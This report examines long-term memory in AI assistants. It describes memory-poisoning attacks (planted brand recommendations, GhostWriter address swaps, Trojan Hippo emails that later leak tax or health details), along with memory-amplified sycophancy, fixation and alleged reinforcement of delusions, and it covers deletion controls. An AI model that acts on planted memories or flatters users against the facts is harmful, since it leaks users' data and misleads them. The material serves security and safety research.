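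| Model | Personal fact, related conversation | Agent task, related work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0% | 66.0% |

When the later conversation was unrelated, the success rate fell to between 0% and 5%. The researchers estimate that the rate could reach 27.5% for Gemini on unrelated agent tasks with the simpler retrieval method.

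Claude stored only three in every hundred such memories, but all of those led to the action the attacker wanted, so its 3.0% is due entirely to how rarely it stored them. An assistant that is careful about what it stores may therefore give little protection once a bad memory gets in by another route, such as a program that edits the memory file directly.

Models seem to act on these memories because they look like useful background. A model that remembers a health condition will adjust its diet advice to suit, and a false condition looks the same to it as a real one. On average across the six models, a false personal attribute influenced 40.0% of later conversations and a planted brand preference influenced 41.5%, counting related and unrelated subjects together. Memories that would make an agent leak data were among the hardest to plant, but once stored, they were the kind every model acted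 on most often. A request to copy a file to a particular address is ordinary office work, and the memory supplies only the address.

These rates describe the models of spring 2026. The May study doesn't cover the newer OpenAI GPT-6.2, Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google Gemini 4 or Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researchers also tested ChatGPT before its June switch to background synthesis. The closest thing they tested to a background process was a separate manager, which was harder to fool but read one exchange at a time rather than years of chats.

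### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have already tried to plant favourable memories of themselves in people's assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on web pages and emails with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The visible purpose is to summarise an article, but the request also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

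A link of this kind is a simpler trick than hiding text in a document. In the first section's notation, the attacks in the May study arrive in d, the attached material. The link puts the company's words in q, where the user's request normally goes, so an assistant that correctly ignored every instruction in a web page could still follow the link's instruction.

Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different requests of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All of the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several requests promoted health or financial sites. The most aggressive contained full marketing copy, including product features for the assistant to remember. The technique has spread partly because free plugins let website owners add such a button without writing code. The plugins'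 makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

The figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any of them later gave a different recommendation. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in Copilot, its own assistant. The report's accounts of a finance chief signing a contract worth millions and a small firm going bankrupt are hypothetical. The number of companies involved is probably higher than 31, because a search of email links would miss links that appeared only as buttons on websites.

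A note calling a company a trusted source may also affect more than shopping advice. Many of these companies' sites have comment sections and forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust what strangers post there. A marketing department that plants such a note to get more citations could therefore make it easier for someone else to attack the company's readers.

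### Assistants that read and send email

When an outsider plants a false memory in a chatbot, the chatbot gives bad advice that its user can still reject, but an agent with access to email can send a confidential message to the wrong person before anyone notices.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in 2024 that an attacker could plant spyware-like instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory. Das and colleagues list this among several demonstrations against real products, including later ones against ChatGPT and Gemini, that used memory as a lasting channel for stealing data. They describe most of these as proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before the companies fixed them. The demonstrations showed that such attacks were possible but didn't measure how often they would work. Two studies from 2026 measured this with simulated office assistants.

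In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter. The agent in their study monitors its user's inbox and calendar and processes each new item automatically, so the user doesn't have to open anything. An attacker might claim in a believable email that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent stores the new address. Days later, when the user asks the agent to send that colleague a document, the agent sends it to the attacker.

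The researchers wrote 16 such scenarios and ran each five times on every combination of five memory systems and four models. Each agent began with memories of an invented five-day working week. On average, the agents stored the false information in about 98% of cases. Once they had retrieved it, they acted on it about 60% of the time, so the whole attack succeeded somewhat less often than that. Results varied a good deal with the memory system, and the lowest rate at which agents acted on the retrieved information was 28%.

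These agents keep a record of nearly everything they receive, which makes the 98% less surprising. Any email that reaches the inbox gets into memory in some form, and the only systems below 100% were the two that rewrite information before saving it. Three of the four models were also small and cheap: GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, is the lighter version of the DeepSeek model in the May study. Stronger models might question a sudden change of address, though Pulipaka and colleagues' results for related agent tasks give little reason to expect this.

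Torres and colleagues also tried a standard prompt injection on the same agents, and it failed almost every time with three of the five memory systems. Those agents had some ability to recognise a command from a stranger. A polite message about a new address contains a false statement but no command, so filters built to catch commands mostly miss it, as a later section on defences explains. By contrast, ExpeL, a memory system that saves past attempts at tasks as examples to learn from, was the least likely to act on false facts but followed the standard injection 92% of the time.

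The attack that Das and colleagues call Trojan Hippo is more selective. The attacker sends one email containing a hidden instruction, which the assistant stores when its user asks it to read the inbox. Nothing happens until the user mentions money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents. The assistant then emails the user's message to the attacker while answering the user's question. Someone who asks for help with a tax return may thus reveal their income, employer and home city to the attacker.

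The simulated user held 100 harmless sessions between the hostile email and the sensitive question. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal information in the user's message reached the attacker.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| List of saved memories | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0, a separate memory manager | 80% | 85% | 0% |
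| Searchable record of past chats | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Recent history kept in full | 100% | 60% | 35% |

As the first row shows, the attack almost never worked without memory, because the assistant no longer had the email in its context when the user brought up taxes. With memory, time gave no protection, and Gemini's attack success rates were about as high after 100 sessions as immediately after the email.

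The first two columns are close to a worst case, because the researchers assumed an attacker who knew how the assistant worked, and they refined the email separately for each type of memory. For GPT-5, they reused the emails developed against GPT-5-mini because of cost, so that column probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Each figure in the other two columns averages 60 runs, and results for the same setup could vary widely with the order of the harmless sessions.

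An agent is vulnerable to this attack if it has lasting memory, reads material from strangers and can send data out, as many useful assistants do. Removing any one of these abilities blocks the attack. An email assistant is of little use if it can't read or send email, so memory is the easiest of the three for a worried user to give up.

### Where are the victims?

Despite these high success rates, the published evidence shows few, if any, people who have lost money or secrets to a poisoned memory. Microsoft found companies trying to poison assistants' memories but identified no user who had been harmed. Security researchers carried out most of the demonstrations that Das and colleagues list.

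Part of the explanation is that every laboratory rate assumes the user has already given the assistant a hostile document. Outside the laboratory, the success rate also depends on a fourth factor, the chance of meeting such a document at all, which none of these studies measured. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in early 2026, according to Das and colleagues. If, to use invented figures, one in 100,000 of them met a hostile page in a given month and the attack worked on half of those, it would succeed against about 4,500 people. The risk to any one user would be 1 in 200,000, so most people would never know anyone it had happened to, but the total would still matter a great deal to OpenAI.

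The conditions in the studies also favour the attacker. Half of the later conversations in the May study were about the subject of the planted memory, far more than would happen by chance. Providers fix the attacks that researchers report, and thieves have older methods, such as fake invoices, that don't depend on an assistant's memory.

But the lack of known victims is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes, because this one is hard for victims to notice. The man with the sore knee gets a plausible recommendation, buys the supplement and sees nothing to report. Even if he became suspicious, he would have to connect the advice to a page he read three weeks earlier. Someone whose tax details leaked through an email assistant might discover the fraud months later and blame a bank or an employer.

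Of the two kinds of attack, planting a recommendation is more likely today. It costs a company little, carries little risk and is already happening, so some assistants have probably stored such notes, though nobody has shown how much the notes change their advice. Theft through an agent's memory would harm each victim more, but the evidence for it comes only from simulations and from demonstrations against products that their makers then fixed.

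Providers are in the best position to find out whether a button worked, because if it had worked on thousands of people, nearly the same sentence about one company would appear in thousands of separate memory stores. Microsoft runs an assistant with such stores, but it based its published count on links in email.

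## Does memory make an assistant flatter, fixate or reinforce delusions?

Accurate memories that nobody planted can also cause trouble. While using ChatGPT to plan summer travel, Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and city council member in Utah, told it that he and his wife were divorcing. Over the following weeks and months, it kept steering unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He complained, but it "wouldn't let go of it", he told the Wall Street Journal. *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?*, by Harrison Dupré for the technology site Futurism, retells his story alongside much darker ones from Futurism's own interviews.

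People attribute two more serious effects to memory, and these don't need an attacker either. An assistant may agree with its user more because it knows the user's views, and it may carry a false belief from one conversation into the next. Controlled tests show fixation and extra agreement fairly clearly. The evidence on delusions consists of simulations, personal accounts and lawsuits, and it doesn't establish how much memory is to blame.

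### Bringing up the wrong facts

An assistant can fixate on a fact simply because the fact is included in every chat. According to *PersistBench*, the major assistants usually add the same set of memories to each new chat, so a memory of the user's divorce is present even when the question is about hiking boots. A small overlap between the question and a memory can then bring that memory into the answer. In some of the benchmark's failures, a phrase in the question matched a phrase in a memory. In others, a broad theme linked two unrelated subjects, or the model attributed the user's traits to someone else the user was asking about.

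The median failure rate of 53% mentioned earlier comes from 200 such cases, which were selected to make models fail. Each has a question and between 4 and 16 memories. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the cases, and an automated search repeatedly revised them to make three other models fail. The researchers kept the 251 of 875 candidates that also made three further models fail, and people then removed the unnatural ones.

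The scoring raised the figure too. Each of the 18 models answered every question three times, and one bad answer out of the three counted as a failure. If only one answer counts, the median failure rate falls to 28%, with a range from 1.5% for GPT-5.2 to 76% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or higher counted as a failure. *Memadapter* (2026) reprints part of the scoring guide, which describes a 3 as "noticeable but limited leakage". Most failures scored a 4, though, so they weren't mainly minor lapses.

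The researchers also swapped the memories in 50 cases for random ones from other cases. Failure rates, which had ranged from 4% to about 60% depending on the model, fell to between 2% and 20%. This shows that the particular memories caused most of the failures. Random memories are arguably closer to everyday use than memories a search has picked for their bad effects, so the lower range may better indicate how often an ordinary user will notice the problem.

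GPT-5.2 was best at ignoring irrelevant memories, but it failed to make full use of relevant ones in 23% of a separate set of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 2% of that set, but it brought up irrelevant facts in 18% of the trick cases. The two abilities were largely unrelated across all the models, so a provider can't assume that an assistant with excellent recall will also leave out irrelevant memories.

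Much of this is merely annoying. One British immigrant to the United States told the Journal that ChatGPT kept trying to send him to British-style pubs. The philosopher Lucy Osler worries that constant personalisation may, less visibly, "confirm certain self-narratives" and make them sound more real. For example, an assistant could keep repeating to someone for years that he is bad with money because he once said so.

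### Agreeing because it knows the user's views

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. The assistant is usually reacting to something the user has just said. With memory, even a neutral question can get a slanted answer, because the software retrieves an opinion the user expressed months ago.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether the Great Wall is visible from space. The memory store contains an old remark in which the user said their school taught that it was. The store accurately records what the user said, but the model wrongly treats the remark as evidence about the wall.

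The widely circulated 97% failure rate for this problem comes from *PersistBench*, which found a median of 97.8% across the 18 models. Twelve models failed more than 95% of the 200 cases, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed 59%. As before, a case counted as a failure if at least one of three answers was bad. With only one answer counted per case, the median is about 87%, and GPT-5.2's rate is 36%.

Removing the memories for five of the models lowered their average failure rate to about 30%. Even that may be too high, because the judge could still see the memories and may have marked some coincidental agreement as sycophancy. The judge also agreed with a human on whether an answer failed in only 78% of the 50 answers checked. Memory still greatly increased sycophancy on these questions, but the 97% is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

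Questions with a known right answer make the effect easier to measure. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated a short conversation for each of 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which most people agree. In each conversation, a user expressed a plausible misconception. They then asked each question in five ways: with no background, with the whole conversation, and with the memories that each of three commercial memory systems had drawn from it.

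Their sycophancy rate is the share of questions the model answered correctly with no background that it then changed to the user's wrong answer. If a model gets 190 dilemmas right with no background and then changes 78 of those answers to the user's wrong ones, its rate is 78/190, or 41%. GPT-5.2's results with Mem0, the memory manager from earlier sections, were close to that.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
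|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Whole earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

(The first row isn't zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next.)

The other four models showed the same pattern. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's reached 69.8%. The science results are much less alarming, since memory roughly tripled GPT-5.2's rate but from a very low base.

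A few lines of memory can do more damage than the full conversation they came from, and Bensal and colleagues blame the step that extracts them. The full conversation includes the assistant's disagreement with the user. Mem0 mostly keeps what the user said and drops the reply, so it stores the misconception without the correction. Mem0's rate on the dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant in the earlier conversation was supportive and 42.1% when it pushed back. With Zep, which seems to keep more of the assistant's side, pushing back reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%.

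Two further results support this explanation. When the user admitted the mistake in the earlier conversation, Mem0's sycophancy rate fell to 6.9%, since the admission came from the user and Mem0 saved it. Replacing Mem0's snippets with a summary of about the same length that covered both speakers lowered the rate to 12.8%, so losing detail is not the main problem. Giving the model the full conversation under the heading of "memories" raised sycophancy from 12.6% to 21.4%, so presentation matters as well.

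Xiang and colleagues found a similar effect with seven memory systems. On factual questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy fell from 74% without memory to 56–63% with it, and its sycophancy rose from 19% to 32–43%. But in their test, giving the model the full conversation was nearly as harmful, with sycophancy at 33%. The difference may come from the conversations. In theirs, the user mentions the belief in a passing remark about habit or experience, so there may have been no correction for a memory system to lose.

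Another remedy tested was to ask the model "Are you sure?" This lowered DeepSeek's average performance with every system tested, by 10 to 28 percentage points. A user who senses flattery and asks the assistant to think again may therefore get a worse answer.

Memory can also make an assistant more accurate. Bensal and colleagues found that in moral cases where the user in the earlier conversation was right and the model alone would have been wrong, stored memories moved the model to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time. The model leans towards whatever the user believed, which helps users who are usually right about the subject.

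These tests used synthetic conversations and memory systems sold to developers. None measured ChatGPT's background synthesis, which could preserve corrections better than Mem0 does or could lose them too. Still, judging by the gap between the table's two columns, asking an assistant with memory about a drug's side effects looks fairly safe in this respect, but it doesn't look safe to ask who was wrong in a family quarrel after months of telling the assistant one side.

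### Carrying a false belief into the next conversation

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) describes how a chatbot and a user could strengthen a false belief together. The user expresses a suspicion, and the chatbot treats it as reasonable. The user becomes surer and says so, and the chatbot reads the conversation, including this stronger statement, before its next reply. In a small simulation, GPT-4o-mini adapted to paranoid users in potentially unhelpful ways within ten turns.

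Without memory, starting a new chat interrupts this loop. Suppose a man suspects that his neighbours are signalling to each other with their window blinds, and an assistant helps him keep a log. If the software saves "the user is tracking his neighbours' signals", it has recorded his suspicion as fact. When he asks the next week where to put his desk, the assistant uses that note and recommends the window with the best view of the blinds.

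An assistant's consistency with its own past statements may do more to sustain delusions than its trained tendency to agree with users. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) separated several routes by which delusional content persists in conversations. The chatbot's consistency with what it had already said was the strongest, ahead of the user's influence on the chatbot and the chatbot's influence on the user. A memory store that keeps the assistant's earlier conclusions could extend that consistency across chats, though the analysis didn't test this.

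Rational users can be drawn into delusions too. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires but doesn't know that the chatbot is sycophantic. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user almost never ended up convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but did so more often as sycophancy increased. A chatbot that merely made things up could also convince the user of something false.

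The most relevant experiment, *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), gave five models the same escalating delusional history at three lengths. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London based the simulated user, "Lee", on psychiatrists' experience and published patient cases, PC Gamer reported. Human raters scored the replies. According to the paper, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro gave riskier replies and tended to get worse as the history grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant were safer and tended to intervene more firmly.

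A longer history is therefore dangerous with some models and protective with others. But Lee's history was a running conversation that the models could read in full. A memory system would have given them only extracts, and the Mem0 results suggest that those might leave out the replies in which a careful model had objected. None of these studies compared responses to a delusional user with a memory feature on and off, so none measures the size of memory's own effect.

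### What users and families report

Many people who have been through a delusional crisis with ChatGPT, or watched a relative go through one, blame its memory. Harrison Dupré spoke to a man whose former wife came to believe she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT. The man compared experiences with another husband in the same position, and both marriages had begun to break down after ChatGPT's memory upgrade in April 2025. Others recalled the upgrade as magical because the chatbot suddenly seemed to know them.

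Chad Nicholls, an entrepreneur and machine learning researcher, spent about six months obsessed with ChatGPT. He had told it about growing up in an abusive religious community, and he says the chatbot took on a religious tone and dwelt on painful moments from his youth. He has no explanation for feeling manipulated "other than the long-term memory".

These accounts show that people had such experiences and linked them to memory, but they can't establish the cause. The speakers worked out the timing afterwards, and reporters noticed them because something had gone wrong. When researchers at King's College London and elsewhere examined 17 reported cases, the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin emphasised sycophancy, describing the result as "a sort of echo chamber for one", according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*.

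More than 20 individual lawsuits now claim that ChatGPT caused psychological or physical harm or death, and several mention memory. One concerns Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man who died by suicide. According to CBS News, his mother alleges that ChatGPT went from a resource to a confidant and, by late 2025, to a "suicide coach". Courthouse News reports that he was struggling after a long relationship ended, and was in therapy and taking medication. The suit claims that GPT-4o stored information across conversations "to create deeper intimacy".

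According to Harrison Dupré, the chat logs in Gordon's case show ChatGPT referring to earlier conversations about his childhood and interests during their last exchange. That is good evidence that it recalled personal material when he was in extreme danger. It is for the court to decide whether the recall contributed to his death or whether the same model would have responded just as badly without it.

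The second case fits the memory theory less well than it first appears. Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), he had told ChatGPT about his diagnosis and medication by autumn 2024. In March 2025, he told it he believed he was the "son of man" but worried this was "a crazy delusion". It replied that doubt was "part of the journey", and later spoke to him as Jesus. He attempted suicide at the end of that month and survived after almost two weeks in hospital.

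His lawyers allege that the memory feature, which was on by default, built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" that ChatGPT used to keep him engaged. But when he nearly died, the feature was still the older list of saved memories, and ChatGPT could not yet draw on past chats. The complaint's passage on memory doesn't link any saved item to a particular reply, and a long-running chat can preserve a delusion through the context window alone. Brinsa points out in *Personalization Gave a Delusion Somewhere to Grow* that the sycophantic update of April 2025 also came too late to explain his worst exchanges.

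In February, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement while the courts establish the facts, since early filings leave out many circumstances (*An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026). A California court has coordinated some of the cases into one proceeding. The post describes OpenAI's work on training ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support, as well as new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but it doesn't mention memory. OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says its newer models are less sycophantic. It called Lines's situation heartbreaking but, according to Brinsa, hadn't answered his specific allegations by mid-September.

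### Two changes in one month

OpenAI introduced the wider memory on 10 April 2025. Later that month, it released a version of GPT-4o that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted was "glazing" (flattering users) too much. The company soon withdrew it and described its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". People whose crises began that spring may have been using a chatbot that remembered more, flattered more, or both.

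A person who says "it all started in April" can't separate the effects of the two changes, and a reporter who collects a hundred such statements can't either. The two changes may also have made each other worse. After a flattering model praises a user's theory one evening, memory lets it bring up the theory the next morning and praise it again, this time as something it and the user have already established.

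Some evidence suggests that memory isn't necessary for these crises. Lines's crisis came before both changes, and Harrison Dupré notes that people have linked similar crises to Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI. GPT-4o was already prone to agree before the April update, so withdrawing that update wouldn't have removed the problem. Memory could still have made crises more common or longer, and the experiments on sycophancy make this plausible.

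### Could memory help someone in trouble?

Memory could also let an assistant notice that a user is becoming unwell. A single message about religious doubt is unremarkable, but it is more concerning if the user has also mentioned bipolar disorder, says he has stopped sleeping and has been writing at four in the morning for a week. An assistant can connect these signs only if it has access to several conversations.

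Lines's own lawyers make a version of this argument, contending that because OpenAI stored so much about him, its safety mechanisms should have reacted as his conversations grew darker. The results with Lee offer some support, because the two safer models used the extra history as a reason to step in. With the same diagnosis stored in memory, one model could suggest calling a doctor while another wrote more scripture.

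False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 in every million users are entering a crisis, and that a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 800 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so about 7% of its warnings would be right. Evidence from several weeks should raise that share, but a warning would still need to be gentle, such as a question about sleep. An assistant that answered every later message in light of a diagnosis would repeat what ChatGPT did with Del Rosario's divorce.

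For this to work, the store would have to keep the user's doubts and the assistant's objections as well as the diagnosis, and Mem0 tended to lose those doubts and objections. A memory that a user "believes he has a divine calling" is dangerous if it omits that he "said he was afraid this was a delusion". Some safety checks still run when a user switches memory off, as the next section explains.

### Separating the causes

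OpenAI's staggered release in 2025 created a natural experiment, because paying subscribers in the United States got the wider memory before those in Britain. If the sycophantic update reached both countries at the same time, comparing them would cancel out its effect. Suppose the share of chats with signs of delusion rose from 0.10% to 0.16% among American subscribers and from 0.10% to 0.12% among British ones (again, invented figures). The extra rise of 0.04 percentage points among the Americans would be an estimate of memory's effect, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. OpenAI has the chats and release dates needed for this comparison.

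Outside researchers would have to use simulated users, partly because they rarely have real conversations to study. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built its users from people's old Reddit posts for this reason. The basic experiment needs an ordinary model and a sycophantic one, each tested with memory on and off. If harmful replies occurred in 5% of chats with neither memory nor sycophancy, 10% with memory alone and 15% with sycophancy alone, a rate of 20% with both would mean that the two effects add up. A rate of 40% would mean that each makes the other worse.

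Every simulated user should return over several weeks and start a new chat each time, because in a single chat the belief would stay in the context window even with memory off. A fifth group could use one long chat to measure that effect separately. The researchers should also vary what is kept in memory, comparing the user's claims alone with those claims plus the assistant's corrections.

Finally, the test should use the ChatGPT website or app, where the provider's memory system is running. Most studies use the developer interface (API) instead. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, because people use the chat product but researchers almost never test it.

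## What do "off" and "delete" actually do?

A user like Brian Del Rosario, who wants ChatGPT to stop bringing up his divorce, now has four options. He can turn memory off, delete the memory of the divorce, delete the chat in which he mentioned it, or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again. Each option acts on something different, and none removes every copy of the fact.

### Four actions in ChatGPT

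Turning memory off stops ChatGPT from using it to personalise answers, but the user's past chats stay in the account. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory on again. For example, a man who turns memory off in May and back on in September to get help with a trip may find that ChatGPT has also created memories from his old chats about his divorce.

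Some accounts have two switches instead of one. When a user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but does not delete the chats themselves. Turning off "Reference saved memories" also turns off "Reference chat history", but deletes no saved memories, according to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*.

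Deleting a saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it in future, but the words remain in the old conversation. Deleting the conversation doesn't delete the saved memory, because ChatGPT stores saved memories separately. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of the original feature, already explained that memories aren't linked to specific conversations. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

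For users with the newer memory summary, the "Delete and turn off memory" command deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off, but it doesn't delete past chats. The summary is incomplete, and OpenAI doesn't specify what the command does to details the summary never showed.

"Don't mention this again" is the weakest of these controls because it only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up. It may be the right one for Del Rosario, who wanted the chatbot to drop the subject and had no need to hide the divorce. It does not help someone who fears another person will read the account.

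### One fact in five places

An earlier section described a user who told her assistant that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder. Suppose ChatGPT can now find this in five places: the chat where she mentioned it, a saved memory, the memory summary, a list of medicines she uploaded to her ChatGPT library, and an email from her pharmacy in a connected Gmail account.

| Action | Chat | Saved memory | Summary | Library file | Email |
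|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn memory off | Stays | Stays | Not specified | Stays | Stays |
| "Don't mention this again" | Stays | Stays | Not specified | Stays | Stays |
| Delete the saved memory | Stays | Deleted | May stay | Stays | Stays |
| Delete the chat | Deleted | Stays | May stay | Stays | Stays |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Stays | Not specified | Deleted | Stays | Stays |
| Delete the file | Stays | Stays | May stay | Deleted | Stays |
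| Disconnect Gmail | Stays | Stays | May stay | Stays | Stays in Gmail, out of ChatGPT's reach |

("Not specified" marks points that OpenAI's help pages don't settle.)

No action in the table is certain to remove more than one copy. To delete the fact, she has to work through all five places, and the number of copies grows as she uses the assistant. If she asks about a painkiller and ChatGPT warns her that it interacts with lithium, that chat now contains another copy. OpenAI's instructions for removing information cover every chat in which she shared or referred to it, including archived ones. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete conversations that have already used her emails.

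The order of the steps probably also matters. ChatGPT builds the summary from the other sources, so if she corrects the summary but leaves the chat in place, the background process could pick the fact up again. It is safer to remove the chats, the file and the email connection before correcting the summary, then check again a few days later, because deletions take time to spread through OpenAI's systems. The "Sources" panel can help with the search, and a user can delete an old chat from there.

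### Limiting memory without turning it off

A memory control can stop writes, so the assistant stores nothing new, or stop reads, so it doesn't use what it has already stored. ChatGPT has several modes that do one without the other, or do both for only some conversations.

Temporary chats never write to memory. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the user chooses before the first message whether the chat can read from it, and the choice can't be changed once the conversation has begun. A "Personalized" chat can use memories, custom instructions and plugins, whereas an "Unpersonalized" one uses none of them. A man choosing a surprise present for his wife might want the personalised version, which can use what ChatGPT knows of her tastes but won't mention the present in a later chat that she might see. The woman who was sharing her screen with colleagues needed the unpersonalised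 one.

Temporary chats don't vanish at once, because OpenAI can hold a copy for as long as 30 days as a safety measure. If the chat used a custom version of ChatGPT that sends data to another company's service, that company may keep the data for longer. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, even if it began without personalisation. Memory can then draw on it, and some of the uploaded files may go into the library.

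With project-only memory, where the account offers it, conversations inside a project can refer to one another but not to anything outside it, and outside conversations can't refer to them. This restores some of the separation that a single store removes. If the user keeps every conversation about her health in one such project, ChatGPT can't draw on them when she asks for help writing to her manager in a chat outside it. The protection depends on her starting each health conversation in the project, and it won't help if she mentions lithium in passing in an outside chat about planning a holiday.

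ChatGPT can still read from regular memory in a locked chat, but new messages there don't affect other chats. Locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT remembered beforehand. If the user later unlocks the chat permanently, ChatGPT can draw on the whole conversation for memory, including everything the user wrote while it was locked.

### What continues when memory is off

Neither the main switch nor an unpersonalised temporary chat stops every use of past conversations. OpenAI states that limited safety and security uses continue in "rare, high-risk situations". OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how they work. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern,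 and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. OpenAI distinguishes these notes from long-term memory, but they still carry information from one conversation into another. If a man writes on Monday that he sees no reason to go on, and on Thursday asks in a new chat about the dose of a common painkiller, a note from Monday lets ChatGPT respond more carefully.

In OpenAI's tests across separate conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates and didn't say whether these are relative increases or percentage points. If the model had responded safely 40% of the time before (an invented figure), a 39% relative increase would bring the rate to about 56%, which would still leave many dangerous conversations with unsafe responses. An increase of 39 percentage points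 would bring it to 79%.

The main argument for the exception is that people may turn memory off for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, long before a crisis. Someone who turned it off last year because of an irritating restaurant suggestion hasn't decided to go without help now. Someone planning to hurt another person could also disable the protection if the memory setting controlled it. The exception seems to have little downside for everyone else, since OpenAI found no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the notes.

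A note about suicidal thoughts is more sensitive than almost anything in ordinary memory, and OpenAI may use one even if the person has chosen "off". The company doesn't publish how many days a note lasts, and its post and help pages describe no way for the user to read, correct or delete one. Some notes will be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a novelist asks about poisons for a plot, the note could omit the novel, and the novelist would have no obvious way to find out. People who know about the notes may also confide less.

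For suicide, the case for the exception is stronger than the case against it, because a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary question about how someone is feeling, while a missed warning could lead to a death. Publishing the retention period and letting users read their notes once the danger had passed would answer much of the objection. The balance could change if the exception is extended to other subjects. OpenAI has raised the possibility of using similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, where a mistaken note could lead ChatGPT to refuse to help a student or security researcher with legitimate work, without them being able to see why.

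### How Gemini, Claude and Copilot compare

The three other large assistants use similar words for their controls, but the controls have different effects. The table draws mainly on Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's privacy instructions for personal Copilot accounts.

| | Gemini | Claude | Copilot |
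|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Saved history on for adults; memory of past chats on in at least one national release | On for individual plans, except for sensitive topics | Not specified |
| Visibility | A summary, officially for paying adults in the United States | A list of topics the user can open | A list of saved memories |
| Deletion | Edit the summary or delete the chat; no single button | Delete one topic or reset everything | Delete one memory or all of them |
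| Retention after deletion | Up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Same policy as for chats; no period given | No period given |

After changes in 2026, all three products keep more information following an action whose effect users might think they already know. Microsoft says that turning off personalisation in an older version of the Copilot app made Copilot forget its memories. In the version available since August, turning off memory leaves saved memories in place until the user deletes them.

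Anthropic has changed how deleting a chat affects Claude's memory. Claude used to rebuild a summary of the user's conversations every 24 hours, so deleting a conversation also removed it from the summary. Claude now saves separate topics during the chat, and those topics remain after the chat is deleted. A user who learned the old rule may delete a chat about a job interview without realising that the interview is still in Claude's memory.

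Until this autumn, Google kept new chats for 72 hours if a user had turned history off. It is now extending that to around two months, McNeal reported in November (*Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, 2026). The same update lets users keep their history without contributing it to training, so some who turned history off to avoid training will no longer need to.

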